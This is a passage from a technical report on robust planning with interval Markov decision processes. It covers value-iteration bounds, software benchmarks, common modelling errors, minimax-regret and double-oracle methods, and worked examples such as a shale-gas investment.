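In the row, $I = 10$ and $\eta = 1/2$, which gives a limit of about 70,700 rounds for a gap of 0.001. The actual number of rounds was a seventh of that, but the formula shows how quickly the work can grow with the length of the path.

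The upper values don't always come down to the true value. Suppose a player can wait indefinitely for free or leave and collect 1. The true value is 1, but an upper value that starts at 5 stays there, because waiting appears to be worth 5 in every round. The remedy is again to merge the states in which the player could circulate forever, keeping only the actions that leave the group. The same example shows why the hand check for a floor needs discounting. An update leaves 5 unchanged, so 5 would pass as a floor. The check for a ceiling works without discounting.

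Expected totals need another step because, unlike probabilities, they have no natural upper limit. Baier and colleagues first bound the expected number of visits to each state. If the chance of ever returning to a state is at most $\rho$, this number is at most $1/(1-\rho)$. Multiplying that bound by the largest reward in the state gives an upper limit on the state's contribution to the total.

Haddad and Monmege extended their method to interval MDPs without listing the vertices, but a single player chooses both the actions and the probabilities. This covers the worst case of a fixed policy, where only the adversary has a choice, and the best case of the whole problem. It does not cover the max-min problem, where the two players have opposing goals.

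### What the programs do now

Meggendorfer and colleagues extended the two-sided method to the max-min problem in 2025. Their framework accepts intervals, other linear constraints, and sets of all distributions within some distance of an estimate. It covers goals including undiscounted totals, the cost of reaching a target and the long-run average reward. Their program guesses an upper bound and verifies it, which usually takes less time than computing a valid one in advance.

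For the undiscounted totals in the next table, the program ran until its two bounds were within a millionth of each other. PRISM used its usual stopping rule, which requires less computation. Both programs ran on existing models with intervals added, using an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Model | States | Actions | Two-sided program | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 92,144 | 78 s | 111 s |
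| frozenlake | 22,500 | 90,000 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 82,944 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

So computing the guarantee took at most about twice as long, and on two of the models it added no time. The new program was also much faster than an earlier one that writes out the whole stochastic game. On a 15-by-15 grid, the earlier program took 136 seconds for the simpler of two variants and did not finish the other within 15 minutes. The new one took less than a second for the simpler variant and 2 seconds for the other. Some of this difference may come from the programming languages, since the earlier program is in Python and the new one is in Java.

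Tests of *IntervalMDP.jl*, which runs the sorting procedure in parallel, covered 35 interval MDPs with between a few tens and tens of millions of transitions. Each test computed the best worst-case chance of reaching a target within 200 steps. On the largest model, the older program bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds and PRISM took 1,235. IntervalMDP.jl took 372 seconds on a four-core processor and 30 on a graphics card. For models with fewer than about 25,000 transitions, the overhead of using the graphics card outweighs the gain.

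These tests ran for a fixed 200 steps, so they did not involve a stopping rule. For problems with no deadline, IntervalMDP.jl stops when the last round's largest change is small. It reports that change, so with discounting a user can work out the error limit, which is 20 times the change at $\gamma = 0.95$. When Meggendorfer and colleagues tried to load the four models in the table into IntervalMDP.jl, it ran out of memory on every one, probably because it stores each transition explicitly.

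These are the main options for interval MDPs.

| Program | Goals for interval MDPs | When it stops without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | reaching a target, undiscounted totals | small change in the values |
| IntervalMDP.jl | reaching a target, discounted rewards | small change in the values |
| Program by Meggendorfer and colleagues | reaching a target, undiscounted totals, long-run averages | lower and upper bounds meet |

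*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) describes a prototype that returns as many acceptable actions as possible in each state, such that every policy built from them meets a target in the worst case. It reads the model with PRISM and solves it with a commercial optimiser. It handled an obstacle course with 113,036 states in 3 to 15 seconds, depending on how the constraints were written, but needed 43 to 67 minutes for a vehicle model with only 567 states. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to the running time.

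For goals such as "keep returning to the depot forever", *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* offers a slightly imprecise value iteration and a somewhat slower exact method.

### Mistakes that a small gap can hide

If a program solves the wrong problem, the floor and ceiling can match at the wrong number. Several mistakes of this kind can be detected from the output.

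*Intervals that cannot sum to one.* Rounding can leave an action with intervals that no probability distribution fits. If an analyst enters three equally likely outcomes as exactly 0.33 each, the total is 0.99, and a program that doesn't check may treat the missing 0.01 as an outcome with value zero. For a steady reward of 10 per period and a discount factor of 0.99, this cuts the value from 1,000 to about 503. If the lower bounds add up to 1.2, the values can grow without limit even at a discount factor of 0.9, because $0.9 \times 1.2$ exceeds 1. Adding up the adversary's probabilities for each action reveals both errors.

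A lower bound of zero can let the adversary rule out an outcome, which may change an undiscounted answer completely. The 2026 paper on automata calls an interval MDP *stable* if it follows the earlier rule that each transition is possible under every assignment or under none. Stable models can be solved with the simpler methods for ordinary MDPs, but others need methods for games. PRISM accepts only models in which the possible outcomes are fixed. An analyst can test whether the zeros matter by replacing them with a tiny positive number and solving again. If an undiscounted answer jumps, the analyst has to decide whether the adversary should really be able to rule out those outcomes.

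In the farmer's problem, the mistake of using one pessimistic assignment for every policy gave the drought-resistant crop a value of 51. That is only a ceiling, and the crop's floor is 27. The analyst can detect the mistake from this gap, unless they also use the fixed assignment to compute the floor.

One possible error is to treat events as independent when they share an unknown. You can see this error in the adversary's list of probabilities if the list has different values for the same unknown, as with the ferry. The opposite error is to keep the link between the events but try only the ends of the interval. For the ferry, trying a few values inside the interval is enough to catch this second error.

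A program can mistakenly let the adversary see the coin before choosing $p$. In the two-action bet with $p$ anywhere in [0.2, 0.9], an even mix guarantees 0.5, but such a program values it at 0.15, the average of the two actions' separate worst cases. Mixing never helps under this error, so a recommendation to always take one action is suspicious when the actions share an unknown. The error can be tested for by computing what the mix earns at several fixed values of $p$. If every result is far above the reported worst case, the adversary must have used a different $p$ for each side of the coin.

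## When the worst case is too cautious a guide

If the interval for $p$ in the opening bet were [0.49, 0.99], the risky option would be worth between 49 and 99, against 50 for the safe one. A max-min chooser would still take the safe option, and so might give up 49 to avoid a loss of at most 1.

Critics object that the rule evaluates each policy at only one point of the uncertainty set and ignores its performance elsewhere. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't react to the drone's flight plan, so planning only for the worst wind may be too cautious.

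The usual reply is that anyone who takes the risky option must believe something extra, for example that $p$ is probably above 0.5. This is correct for the payoff itself, because the worst-case value is the most that the intervals alone guarantee, whether or not there is a hostile opponent. But the intervals also limit how much a choice can lose compared with the best alternative, and a rule based on that limit leads to a different choice.

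Ignoring the worst case has its own risks. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* constructs an MDP with two possible sets of transition probabilities. The 2021 paper proves that the best policy for one set has a lower worst-case value than the max-min policy, and that the gap grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so the loss can be a fixed share of the maximum. This is one constructed case, so it doesn't show how large the loss usually is.

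### What caution costs

For the machine's owner, maintenance raises the worst-case value by about 10%. It lowers the value by about 4% at the interval midpoints and by about 13% if the machine turns out to be as reliable as the intervals allow.

Caution can also be free over a wide range and then suddenly expensive. Kamiński, Jakubczyk and Szufel (2017), in *A framework for sensitivity analysis of decision trees*, describe an investor whose land holds shale gas with an estimated probability of 0.7. The investor can sell the land for 800 (in thousands of dollars) or spend 300 on drilling and earn 2,500 if there is gas. A third plan starts with a test that costs 50. It comes out positive for 90% of sites with gas and negative for 70% of sites without it. The land then sells for 1,000 after a positive result and 600 after a negative one. If $g$ is the probability of gas, the three sensible plans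 have these expected values:

| Plan | Expected value | At $g = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $800$ | 800 |
| Drill now | $2500g - 300$ | 1,450 |
| Test, then drill if positive and sell if negative | $280 + 1710g$ | 1,477 |

Testing is best if the estimate of 0.7 is right, and a max-min investor also tests as long as the interval around it has a half-width below 0.396. With a wider interval, the max-min investor sells, which gives up 677 if the estimate is right.

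Medical models show smaller changes of plan. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) compares eleven threshold rules for moving patients to intensive care early. The sixth rule was best for the estimated probabilities, and the fifth had the best worst case under all three uncertainty sets tested. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), a doctor chooses drug doses for patients in five states of health. The best policy for the estimated probabilities was very sensitive to small errors in them, but planning against an adversary that chose probabilities separately in each state was too pessimistic.

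Planners who can say which values are likely can compromise between average and worst-case performance. To do so they need a probability distribution over the values, which intervals alone don't supply. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) treats an ageing machine with four states, a discount factor of 0.95 and uncertain costs instead of uncertain probabilities. Its planner has a probability distribution over the costs and weighs average performance against performance in the bad tail. The most cautious policy always repaired the machine in its last state and sometimes did so in the two states before. The researchers report large gains in robustness for a small loss of expected value.

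### Choosing by regret

An option's regret is its average shortfall from the best choice for the true probabilities. In the opening bet, the safe option's regret peaks at 30 when $p = 0.8$, and the risky option's peaks at 10 when $p = 0.4$. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, so it chooses the risky option here, while max-min chooses the safe one.

Randomising reduces the maximum regret further. If the person takes the risky option with probability $x$, the regret is $30(1-x)$ at $p = 0.8$ and $10x$ at $p = 0.4$. The maximum regret is lowest when these are equal, at $x = 0.75$, where both are 7.5. But the worst-case value is then 42.5, compared with 50 for the safe option.

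The adversary has to randomise too, because if it committed to a single $p$, the decision maker could pick the better option for that $p$ and have no regret. The adversary's best strategy is to choose 0.4 three quarters of the time and 0.8 otherwise. Under this mix, either option has an average regret of 7.5.

In a one-step problem, regret is always largest at a vertex of the uncertainty set. The gap between a rival option's expected value and the chosen option's is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the adversary can run the sorting procedure on the payoff differences for each rival, assigning probability first to the outcomes where the rival gains most. It then picks the rival with the largest gap.

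The drought-resistant crop earns 90 more than the first crop in a dry season, the same in a normal one and 90 less in a wet one. If the farmer plants only the first crop, the adversary makes dry seasons as likely as possible, and the regret is 9. If the farmer plants only the drought-resistant crop, the adversary makes wet seasons as likely as possible, and the regret is 45. The largest regret is smallest, at 7.5, when the first crop has 5/6 of the land. This split has a worst-case value of 43.5. The max-min split, with 5/9 of the land for the first crop, has a worst-case value of 46, but its regret can reach 20.

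A drawback of the regret rule is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the opening bet also includes a gamble that pays 150 if the event does not occur, and the person must pick one option outright. The new gamble is worth 90 at $p = 0.4$ and 30 at $p = 0.8$. The largest regret is now 40 for the safe option and 50 for both the risky option and the new gamble, so the person switches from the risky option to the safe one. Under max-min, each option's score depends only on its own payoffs, so adding an option can't reorder the others.

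### Regret over many steps

In an MDP, the benchmark is the best policy for the true transition probabilities. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses this definition for a finite list of possible MDPs. In this report's notation it is

$$\text{regret}(\pi,P) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi',P) - R(\pi,P).$$

In the max-min game the adversary only has to lower $R(\pi,P)$. Here every change in $P$ also changes the benchmark, so the adversary must find the best policy for each assignment it considers.

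The machine example shows how much the probabilities that maximize regret can differ from the max-min ones. Against an owner who always maintains the machine, the regret-maximizing adversary sets the failure probability to 0.1 without maintenance and 0.08 with it, and the repair probability to 0.8. Running the machine without maintenance is then worth 90.1 and maintaining it is worth 73.5, a regret of 16.6. Most of this regret comes from raising the value of the action the owner doesn't use, and the repair probability is at the end of its interval that a max-min adversary would avoid. Against an owner who never maintains the machine, the largest regret is 14.0. If the owner must pick one of these two policies, the regret rule favours skipping maintenance, while the max-min rule favours maintaining the machine.

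The worst assignment may not even be at the interval ends. Consider a player who wins 100 with probability $p$ on each attempt to open a lock, and who after a failure can give up or spend a period preparing another attempt. With a discount factor of 0.8, the next attempt comes two periods later and counts for 0.64 as much. Giving up after one failure is worth $100p$, while persisting is worth

$$\frac{100p}{0.36 + 0.64p}.$$

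The regret of giving up is the difference. It is zero at $p = 0$, where there is nothing to win, and at $p = 1$, where the first attempt succeeds. In between it rises to 25 at $p = 0.375$. An analyst who tried only the ends of the interval [0, 1] would conclude that giving up has no regret. The earlier proof for fixed policies fails here because the difference between two ratios can rise and then fall, even though neither ratio can.

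In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) give a Bellman equation for the regret of a policy when there are finitely many possible models. Dynamic programming with this equation finds the exact minimax regret if the uncertainties are independent. If the uncertainties are dependent, they plan with *options*, courses of action lasting several steps. Longer options take more computation but can give better policies.

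### The double oracle method

A regret game usually has too many policies and probability assignments to list. The *double oracle* method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, builds up a small part of the game until that part is enough to solve the whole game. An oracle here is a procedure that finds one player's best response.

1. Give each player a small starting set of strategies.
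2. Solve the game restricted to these sets. The solution is an equilibrium, usually with a random mix for each player.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mix among all strategies, including those outside the sets.
4. Stop if neither player gains by switching to the best response. Otherwise add the new strategies and go back to step 2.

In the opening bet, the sets might start with only the safe option and only $p = 0.4$.

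| Round | Decision maker's set | Adversary's set | Regret in the small game | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 0.4 | 0 | $p = 0.8$ |
| 2 | safe | 0.4, 0.8 | 30 | risky option |
| 3 | safe, risky | 0.4, 0.8 | 7.5 | none |

When the method stops, each mix is a best response to the other, so the two form an equilibrium of the whole game. It must stop if both players have finitely many strategies, since at worst it lists them all. Before then, it gives bounds on the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. The lower bound is the average regret of the decision maker's best response to the adversary's current mix. The upper bound is the largest regret of the decision maker's current mix, which the adversary's best response to that mix gives.

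Gilbert and Spanjaard (2016), in *A double oracle approach to minmax regret optimization problems with interval data*, applied the method to route planning. The cost of each road is known only to lie within an interval, and the traveller wants a route that never costs much more than the best one. Finding the single route that minimises the largest possible excess is NP-hard. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) shows that a traveller who chooses among routes at random can solve the integer program's linear relaxation instead, which is easier.

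Both best responses in this game are ordinary shortest-path problems. The traveller takes the shortest route under the average costs in the adversary's mix. The adversary picks a rival route, makes its roads as cheap as possible and makes all other roads as expensive as possible. If $t_i$ is the probability that the traveller uses road $i$, the rival that causes the most regret is the shortest route when each road costs

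$$l_i + t_i(u_i - l_i),$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of its interval. A road that the traveller often uses is a poor choice for the rival route, because making it cheap helps the traveller as well.

Gilbert and Spanjaard compared the method with solving the whole linear program and with two cutting-plane methods, which add constraints only when needed. The table gives average times over 100 runs, with the faster cutting-plane method in the last column. The two city maps have between 264,000 and 322,000 nodes, and each road's interval extends at most 10% above and below its length.

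| Network | Double oracle | Linear program | Cutting planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes | 0.15 s | 6.9 s | 2.3 s |
| Layered, 2,002 nodes | 52.7 s | 2.6 s | 6.2 s |
| New York City | 48.7 s | 107.1 s | 253.2 s |
| San Francisco Bay | 11.6 s | 90.6 s | 29.4 s |

The sets stay small in the random networks because only a few short routes matter, but in the layered networks every route has the same number of roads, so the number of routes worth considering becomes very large.

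They also measured the regret of the route planned with the midpoint of every interval. An earlier theorem guarantees that this route's largest regret is at most twice the smallest possible, and in New York it was on average at most 1.23 times the smallest. Planning with midpoints gives no guarantee about the total cost, but it limited regret well here.

### A test on restless bandits

Gilbert and Spanjaard put intervals on costs. *Restless and Uncertain* (Killian, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies the double oracle method to *restless bandits* with intervals on transition probabilities. In these problems, a planner can act on only a few of many separate processes in each round, and all of them keep changing whether or not the planner acts. One test case is a maternal health programme that sends automated messages and must choose which mothers to contact each week.

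Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in such problems, so the team trained neural networks to approximate them. The planner's network learns a policy that does well on average against the adversary's mix. The adversary needs two learners. One searches for the best policy under the current probabilities, which serves as the benchmark, and the other adjusts the probabilities to widen the gap between that benchmark and the planner's policy.

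They tested the method on three simulated problems:

- In an artificial problem, a process in the good state can stay there only if the planner acts. The chance of staying lies in [0, 1], [0.05, 0.90] or [0.10, 0.95], depending on the type of process.
- The maternal health problem has three levels of engagement, and most intervals are 0.5 wide.
- In an epidemic model, the planner divides a budget between regions, paying for distancing messages or masks.

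The artificial problem shows why simple planners do badly. A planner who assumes the lower ends of the intervals acts on the third type first, and one who assumes the upper ends acts on the first type first, but either ranking can be badly wrong. In a single choice among the three types, always acting on the same one risks a regret of at least 0.9, while choosing each with probability one third limits the regret to about 0.62.

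The team compared the double oracle policy with five others: three planners that assumed the lower ends, midpoints or upper ends of the intervals, a neural network trained on the midpoints, and random choice. Results are averages over 50 random seeds of 10-round games. The double oracle policy had the lowest regret in all three problems, about half that of the best alternative in the maternal health problem. It also did best when the team narrowed the intervals to half or a quarter of their width. In games of up to 100 rounds, the alternatives' regret grew to as much as double, while the double oracle policy's stayed very low.

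These regrets are probably too low for every policy, because the benchmark was only the best policy in the experiment and the adversary was only the trained network. The team's proof that the method reaches the minimax regret policy in finitely many steps requires exact best responses, finitely many probability settings for the adversary and a simple choice between acting and not acting. It also relies on a rule for choosing processes that is optimal only in the limit of very many processes. The experiments did not meet these conditions. They are evidence that the method beats simple planners, but they don't show how close it comes to the true minimum regret.

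### Breaking ties among max-min policies

A decision maker can keep the best worst-case value and use the rest of the uncertainty set to break ties between the policies that achieve it. Abate and colleagues call a policy *best-effort* if no other policy does at least as well for every choice of probabilities in the set and better for some. They prove that a policy that is both max-min and best-effort always exists when the adversary's choices are independent across states.

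In their example, a player starts in a state with no reward and wants to reach one with a reward of 1 per period. One action gets there with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The worst case is $\xi = 0$, where neither action ever reaches the rewarding state, so every policy is max-min. But the second action is better whenever $\xi$ is positive. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\xi = 0.5$, always taking the second action is worth 6.2, compared with 4.5 for always taking the first.

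Their algorithm narrows the candidates in stages:

1. Find all the max-min policies. If there is only one, it is best-effort, because a policy that dominated it would also be max-min.
2. If several remain, keep those with the highest value under the most favourable probabilities.
3. If there is still a tie, compare how fast the values rise as the probabilities move away from the worst case, and keep the policies that rise fastest. A similar comparison at the best case settles any remaining ties.

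They tested the second stage in PRISM, on grids where a robot tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. For each direction, the robot can choose between two actions. One has a fixed probability of slipping, and the other has a slipping probability that lies in an interval with that fixed value as its upper end. Both have the same worst case, but the second is never more likely to slip and may be less likely to.

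PRISM on its own tended to keep whichever action the model listed first. On the grid with 10,000 states, it chose the better action in 85% of states when that action came first and in 21% when it came second. With the extra stage, it chose the better action in every state in every test. The extra stage roughly doubled the running time on small grids but added only about 11% on the largest.

The method helps only when the worst cases tie exactly. With the interval [0.49, 0.99], the safe option's worst case is better by 1, so a best-effort chooser still takes it. Accepting any policy whose worst case is within a small margin of the best would solve this, but Abate and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

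### Learning from evidence of unknown quality

Max-min can be so cautious that a decision maker ignores evidence. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study someone who wants to know whether a statement is true and receives $n$ independent signals. Each signal is correct with the same unknown probability $\pi$, which lies between 1/2 and 1. A max-min adversary would set $\pi = 1/2$, which makes the signals worthless, so the decision maker would ignore them no matter how many there were. Che and colleagues therefore use regret, measured as the squared difference between the decision maker's belief and the belief of someone who knows $\pi$.

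With one signal and even prior odds, a person who knows $\pi$ assigns probability $\pi$ to a hypothesis after seeing a signal that supports it. If the decision maker instead assigns it probability $a$, the regret is $(\pi - a)^2$, which is largest at $\pi = 1/2$ or $\pi = 1$. The choice that minimizes the largest regret is the midpoint, $a = 3/4$. The adversary picks each end half the time.

With two signals, the adversary still mixes the two ends but puts more weight on 1/2. With three, it replaces the perfect signal with one of intermediate quality, because a perfect source would always produce three matching signals and the decision maker could react strongly to a unanimous result and cautiously to a split one. As $n$ grows, the adversary mixes worthless signals with signals of quality about $1/2 + 0.8/\sqrt n$, which is 0.58 for 100 signals. The signals get weaker just fast enough to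 offset their growing number, so the worst-case regret does not approach zero.

If the true quality is fixed and above 1/2, the robust learner does eventually find the truth, but more slowly. For large $n$, the error shrinks like

$$e^{-\Xi\sqrt n}, \qquad \Xi \approx 3.2\,(2\pi - 1),$$

while the error of someone who knows $\pi$ shrinks at least as fast as an exponential in $n$ itself. To square a small error, for example to go from 0.01 to 0.0001, the robust learner needs about four times as many signals, and the informed one needs about twice as many. Che and colleagues call this difference the price of robustness. With large samples, the robust learner's belief is almost always closer to 1/2 than the evidence warrants. With small samples it can be too confident, since a belief of 3/4 after one signal is too strong if the signal is right only 60% of the time.

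The problem arises because the interval extends to the point where signals are worthless. Che and colleagues point to a model by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which every possible signal is informative by at least a fixed amount. In that model, even a max-min learner finds the truth.

### Narrowing the intervals

In the opening bet, if the observed frequency is 0.6, the risky option becomes the max-min choice once the interval's half-width falls below 0.1. Under Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 185 trials at 95% confidence. With only 50 trials, the half-width is 0.19. An analyst could shrink it to 0.1 by accepting a higher error rate, but Hoeffding's bound on that rate would then be 74%.

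The next table compares the rules on the opening bet. The last two columns assume that $p$ can really be anywhere in [0.4, 0.8].

| Rule | Probability of taking the risky option | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min, with or without best-effort | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Minimax regret, no randomising | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Minimax regret, randomising | 0.75 | 42.5 | 7.5 |
| Max-min on the narrower interval [0.55, 0.65] | 1 | 40 | 10 |

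Someone who narrowed the interval without evidence would report a worst-case value of 55, when the true figure is 40. The choice itself is defensible, but the regret rule leads to the same choice without requiring a false claim about $p$.

Kamiński and colleagues ask how wide the intervals can get before the decision changes. For each plan that is best at the estimates, they compute how far the probabilities can move before another plan might be better, and how far before another plan has a better worst case. In the shale-gas problem, testing is certain to be best only if the estimated probability of gas, 0.7, is off by less than 0.034, but it has the best worst case for errors up to 0.396. If the test's accuracy can also vary, by a tenth as much, these limits fall to 0.029 and 0.371. An investor who is sure that the probability of gas is between 0.4 and 1 can therefore follow the max-min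 plan, which is to test, without deciding how wide the interval should be.

The better choice can change and then change back as the intervals widen, so it's worth checking every width up to the largest plausible one. For example, one option might pay 200 with an estimated probability of 0.1 and 100 otherwise, and another might pay 108 with an estimated probability of 1 and 50 otherwise. If the probabilities can be off by 0.02, the first option has the better worst case, 108 against 106.8. If they can be off by 0.1, the second is better, 102.2 against 100. At 0.3 the first is better again, 100 against 90.6, because its payoff can't fall below 100.
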